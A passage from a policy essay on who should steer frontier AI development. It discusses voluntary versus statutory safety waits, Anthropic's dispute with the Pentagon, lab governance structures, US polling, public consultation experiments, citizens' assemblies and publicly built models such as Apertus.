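Karpf overstates his case when he says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at every leading company, and he had already proposed letting them block dangerous models. Karpf also complains that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, but a rule that benefits a company can still be a good one. His point about enforcement doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and Anthropic's later conduct supports it.

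In November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. These are real sacrifices, and they count against the view that the company only talks. Still, its own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei proposes for the law. A company that fears losing to faster rivals has good reason to choose a shorter wait for itself, so a voluntary limit is a poor substitute for a law.

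Suppose the heads of the leading labs agreed to a 60-day wait, or a regulator imposed the same wait under a statute. Both waits could cover the same models and reduce risk by the same amount, but the executives could cancel theirs in private whenever it became inconvenient. Competition law might also forbid their agreement, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. People who objected to the regulator's wait would have ways to contest it. An American regulator usually has to publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments and give reasons. Courts can strike the rule down, and voters can replace the legislators who gave the regulator its power.

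A single lab needs much less authority to slow down its own work than the industry would need to agree on a collective slowdown, because a collective slowdown could delay treatments for people who are ill now. Engineers can best judge how long a safety test takes, but patients and everyone exposed to the risks should have a say in how much delay to accept.

A statute would not remove every objection. Companies might write much of it, and people outside the United States would have no vote on an American rule that affected them. For now, Congress seems unlikely to adopt Amodei's version, which has met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

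### When an elected government objects

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a harder case because the other side was an elected government. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions (The Next Web, "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case," October 2026).

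In February 2026, President Trump accused Anthropic of endangering troops and ordered the federal government to stop working with it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the company was patriotic but kept to its "red lines" (Ma, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts military contractors from doing business with it (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

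The courts have disagreed. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

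A supplier can normally turn down a contract, and a government that dislikes its terms can buy elsewhere. Anthropic needed no mandate from voters to refuse, and the government went well beyond buying elsewhere when it restricted what other firms could do. But if only a few companies can supply something the military needs, their terms of sale start to become defence policy. People who welcome Anthropic's limits might not accept the same power in a company that refused to let the government use its models to catch tax evaders.

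Critics who want elected governments to control AI face an equally awkward case, because this elected government refused to rule out mass surveillance of its own citizens. Winning an election doesn't make every demand legitimate, which is why constitutions protect people from governments they elected. These protections may also be inadequate. Amodei points out that the US government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, and that AI could now transcribe the recordings and work out who is disloyal.

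His limits may therefore be good even though he is the wrong person to make the final decision on them. In June he asked for laws that would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance. If Congress passed these laws, they would apply to every supplier and every future president, whereas Anthropic's refusal covers only its own products.

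### Who can remove the people in charge?

The labs might have a better claim to steer AI if outsiders could hold them to account by imposing consequences for their decisions. Both companies have unusual structures that are supposed to provide this accountability, and Amodei himself thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough for AI companies.

Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group, the company that makes ChatGPT. The Foundation held about 26% of the shares after the restructuring, but its control comes from a special right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can also halt the release of a model. But the Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and when the restructuring took effect, nearly all of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they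 were mostly supervising themselves.

OpenAI's history also shows that a legal power to remove a chief executive may not work in practice. After the old non-profit board fired Altman in 2023, pressure from employees and investors brought him back, and most of the directors responsible left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

Anthropic, which became publicly traded on 19 November 2026, relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust could at first choose one of five directors and gained more power over time, under a plan described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It can now elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public. The trustees have no financial stake in the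 company. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

The same filing describes a single special share that gives Amodei and his six co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so outside shareholders can't outvote them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust. In early October, the Trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats but had left one empty, and the chief executive could break a tie, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Amodei would therefore have had the deciding vote if the Trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three. The agreement that governs the Trust was not public then, so outsiders could not check how anyone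 might remove a trustee or dissolve the Trust.

The public can enforce very little in either structure. Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But only shareholders can sue over that balance, and in a listed company as large as Anthropic, those suing must together own at least $2 million of its stock.

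OpenAI has one form of public oversight that Anthropic lacks. State attorneys general supervise charities, and those of California and Delaware set conditions before they let OpenAI restructure. One condition requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. Anthropic has no charity at its head, so no attorney general has this power over it. Even at OpenAI, only the voters of two American states elect the officials who provide this oversight, and most of the people who use ChatGPT, or whose jobs it changes, live elsewhere.

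## How publics could steer AI, and what happened when they were asked

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI should slow down, but how many say so depends on the question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults in late September, 77% said AI companies should stop or slow down. A week earlier, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults a similar question, and 55% gave one of those answers. Quinnipiac offered a halt or slowdown "until their safety can be evaluated", while CBS attached no condition (Hendrix, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). This difference in wording probably explains much of the gap, because it is easier to agree to a delay that has a purpose and an end.

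Support for regulation is just as broad. The University of Southern California surveyed 2,980 Americans in October for a podcast about AI and data centres. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 68% of Republicans and 73% of daily AI users. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards were put in place.

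Poll questions about regulation are more informative when they mention a drawback, because people can easily endorse regulation when they aren't reminded of any. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that when the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April to weigh stricter rules against America's lead over China, a majority chose the rules.

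There is much less agreement about who should write the rules. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 39% of the 2,140 adults in a September AP-NORC poll said they trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party. In the California survey, 71% said they did not trust big technology companies at all to develop data centres in society's interest, but 59% said the same of the national government.

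### Wanting a say, and voting on it

Someone who wants the government to regulate AI may be happy to leave the details to experts. Few of these polls asked whether people wanted a say themselves. One that did surveyed 1,502 registered voters for Who Decides, a non-profit launched in September by Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reports for Semafor that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. Put that way, the choice is easy, and Who Decides exists to campaign for a public say.

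The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. This result is more convincing because it doesn't help the sponsor, and it fits a much larger survey from January. Blue Rose Research (2026) questioned 8,559 people and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

Bores had already run for Congress on AI regulation and lost the Democratic primary. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the political fund backed by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, spent more than $7.6 million against him, while the Anthropic-funded Public First Action spent money supporting him. With so much money in the race, his defeat is weak evidence of what voters thought of his AI policy. Gioino compares AI with gun control, where most Americans have wanted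 stricter laws for decades but Congress rarely acts. Politicians can safely ignore a majority whose members choose candidates for other reasons.

### The White House Accord

The heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, two days after Quinnipiac finished its interviews. Austin describes the accord as a voluntary, "morally binding" agreement under which the companies regulate themselves and meet regularly to set safety standards. Shortly before, Trump had threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against companies that tried to slow AI down.

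OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release safety testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But Austin argues that this arrangement works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The labs fund the new body and no government agency oversees it, so it falls short of the independent standards that 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted.

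Austin goes too far in calling the administration's stance "undemocratic in the most basic sense" because officials have replaced the public's preferences with their own. Elected governments often defy polls, sometimes wisely, and voters can remove them for it. But the threat of removal is weak for an issue that ranks last of 13, and Congress, where opponents could have argued in public and forced a vote, had no part in the Accord. Moving decisions about AI from companies to an elected government therefore doesn't guarantee that those decisions will follow public opinion, even when it is lopsided.

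### When the labs asked

OpenAI and Anthropic have also consulted members of the public directly. Whether that gave anyone a share in steering AI depends partly on who set the agenda, who took part, and whether the company had to follow the result.

In May 2023, OpenAI announced "Democratic Inputs to AI", a programme of ten $100,000 grants for teams to test ways of asking people what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners tried methods such as online deliberation in small groups and chatbots that interviewed people about their values. OpenAI chose the subject and the teams, and said at the outset that the results would not bind it. In a January 2024 report, OpenAI acknowledged that participants recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI than other people. It then set up a small team to continue the work.

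In October 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used the public's views to train a model. For "Collective Constitutional AI", they asked roughly 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote and shows which statements have support across the groups. Anthropic's researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements and turned the most widely supported ones into a "constitution", the list of principles a model learns to judge its own answers by.

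About half of the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on making AI accessible to disabled people. When the researchers trained one small model on each, the two did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. This is good evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules without making a model worse. The model was an experiment, though, so the results don't show that the public steered Claude. The clearest effect on a product came in March 2024, when Anthropic added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

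OpenAI sought public input again in August 2025 with "Collective alignment", a survey of just over 1,000 people in several countries. Participants ranked possible answers to sensitive questions, and OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they did not, OpenAI adopted some changes and postponed or rejected others. The participants influenced the rules for a real product, but OpenAI wrote the document, selected the questions and decided which disagreements would lead to changes.

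Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026. Its staff wrote the document after seeking comments from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude, and did not repeat the public vote.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale that rates such exercises by how far an organisation has handed a decision over to a democratic process. All of these experiments would sit near the bottom, since each company kept the final decision. The labs also asked only how a chatbot should answer. They did not ask how fast to build more powerful models, or whether to build them at all, which is what the pollsters' respondents worry about.

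### Participation without power

Scholars of participatory AI, which involves affected people in designing or governing AI systems, had predicted much of this. In "Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" (2022), Mona Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images for a training set participate as workers, usually without credit. People who attend a workshop are consulted, and the designers can ignore them afterwards. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which the people affected share power. Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a company cites the first two kinds to make a product look democratic.

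"Power to the People?" (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, gives an example closer to the third. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe the Māori language. Its community recorded about 300 hours of speech in ten days. The broadcaster kept control of the recordings and turned down outside companies that wanted them, so the community decided what the data was for and who could use it. A community can do that when it owns something the developer needs, but someone who loses a job because an employer buys Claude has nothing to withhold from the developer.

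The 2025 essay series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes warnings that online consultations can produce a lot of activity but no influence. Two of its contributors, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels, criticise the use of AI simulations in place of citizens. Such simulations are cheap and fast, but they can't object to how someone uses their answers.

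The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks participation would often be a mistake even if it gave people power. In "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2023), he opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to use. He gives five reasons. First, only some kinds of power need democratic approval, chiefly the power to make decisions that bind people, and much of AI doesn't involve that power. Second, where AI does need public control, legislatures, agencies and courts already exist to provide it. Third, participation takes time and money, so it favours people who have both. Fourth, participants may overlook moral problems that don't concern them. Fifth, participation is a poor way to correct injustices such as racial bias, since a majority may be content with a biased system. Himmelreich would rather make existing public agencies more democratic.

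Merel Noorman and Tsjalling Swierstra answer the first premise in "Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective" (2023). When AI helps run an electricity network, its decisions bind everyone connected to the grid. The same is true of a decision to release a model that could help criminals attack hospitals. Himmelreich's second premise fits poorly with a country whose legislature has left safety testing to voluntary promises, though he could fairly answer that the remedy is a better legislature. Organisers can choose participants by lot and pay them to reduce the bias towards people with spare time.

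His last two premises still stand, but they also apply to elections, and democracies deal with the problems they describe through courts and constitutional rights. The remaining argument is a good one against consulting the public about every product, but it is much weaker against giving people a say in a few very large decisions, such as how fast the most powerful systems should improve.

### An assembly to set the pace

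The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want ordinary people to decide how fast frontier AI develops. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they propose a citizens' assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both the labs and national governments. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot to mirror a population. Its members hear evidence, deliberate, and then make recommendations or decisions.

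Landemore and Tang start by asking why the race continues if Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. They answer with a game called the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a hare. The stag represents a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare represents the temporary lead that one lab or country gains by racing on.

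Suppose a share of the stag is worth 3, a hare is worth 1, and waiting at a post after someone else has left is worth nothing. With two hunters, each should stay if the other is more than one-third likely to stay. With five hunters acting independently, a hunter who stays gets a share only if the other four also stay, so each of those four must be about 76% likely to stay. The more rivals there are, the more each must trust the others to slow down, even if all of them want the slowdown.

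In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each player's best choice whatever the others do, so somebody has to force them to cooperate. In a stag hunt, players will cooperate if they trust the others to do the same. Landemore and Tang say that trust requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could do the verification, but a rival government will not rely on people whom the labs engage and who apply the labs' definitions of danger. The assembly is meant to provide the credibility these evaluators lack.

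The proposal depends on the players preferring a shared slowdown to the lead, as in a stag hunt. Hendrix quotes Trump telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believes this values the lead more than a shared slowdown, so it faces something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and a trusted witness would not persuade it to slow down. The proposal is more promising for the labs, whose leaders at least say that they would slow down together.

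An assembly also needs someone to act on its conclusions. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017, and the recommendation mattered because parliament took up the report and the government held a referendum the next year. The Global Assembly of 2021 brought together 100 people chosen by lot from around the world to discuss climate change, but no government had to act on its declaration. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* suggests a way to give a national body some leverage. A randomly selected council would choose a few acceptable constitutions for AI models, and the US government would award contracts only to companies that adopted one of them.

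### Public AI

Governments could also build AI themselves. Public AI means models or computing capacity that public bodies own, fund or govern for public purposes. Its supporters often call it a public option, because people could still choose a commercial product.

Switzerland has a working example of publicly built AI. In September 2025, two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model in two sizes. They also published the training data and code, so outsiders can check how the model was made, which isn't possible with ChatGPT or Claude. Apertus was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English.

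Training the larger version of Apertus took roughly six million graphics-processor hours. At a commercial rent of $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost $12 million to $18 million, excluding salaries, earlier experiments and later improvements. Altman has said that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost more than $100 million. In its developers' tests of general knowledge and language, the larger Apertus scored about the same as a Meta model of equal size from July 2024. It was well behind the best commercial models of its time at mathematics and programming. A small country can therefore afford a useful model that outsiders can inspect, but this sum isn't enough to build one that competes with the best.

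A different idea is public ownership of existing companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69% of respondents would force AI companies to hand half of their stock to a public wealth fund. The fund would distribute the profits, but whether it would change what the companies build depends on who votes the shares.

### How the two proposals hold up

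The worst problem with a citizens' assembly is that it is slow. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore accepts that there may not be time for the ideal version, with meetings in person in as many countries as possible. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* suggests that AI companies could use their own models to question hundreds of millions of people within a week, but this would let the companies run the process that is supposed to restrain them. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* offers a better answer, in which an assembly sets limits in advance, officials can act quickly within those limits in an emergency, and the assembly reviews their conduct afterwards. Public AI also lags behind. Apertus, a public model, matched a model more than a year older than itself, and a public model can't slow the development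 of anyone else's.

The experiments with chatbot rules are encouraging about the public's ability to handle technical questions, but writing principles is easier than judging whether a large group of AI agents is safe. Assembly members would depend on witnesses, and many of the best-informed witnesses work for the labs or used to. Public AI helps because a country that trains its own models employs people who understand the technology and have no shares in an AI company. They could advise an assembly or a regulator.

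Neither proposal removes the uncertainty about what the labs are building. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, and hard to change by the time they are clear. An assembly that meets once would have to guess. It could do better by attaching conditions to its decision, such as a halt if models fail a particular test, and by meeting again as evidence arrives. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* more broadly criticizes research that concentrates on temporary groups chosen by lot, and argues for more attention to the enduring publics that shape how people act together. Public AI deals with uncertainty by trying a different path while the companies follow theirs, which offers some protection against alternatives being crowded out.

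AI's effects cross borders, which in principle favours a global assembly. Every poll described here asked only Americans, whereas a global assembly would include people in countries with no leading lab and no vote in Washington. But the more independent the assembly is of governments, the less reason any government has to obey it. By contrast, Swiss institutions have actual authority over Apertus. People abroad can download the model and adapt it to their own language, but they have no vote on what the Swiss train next. The same openness would be dangerous in a much more capable model, because its makers could not recall it if someone in another country used it to cause harm.
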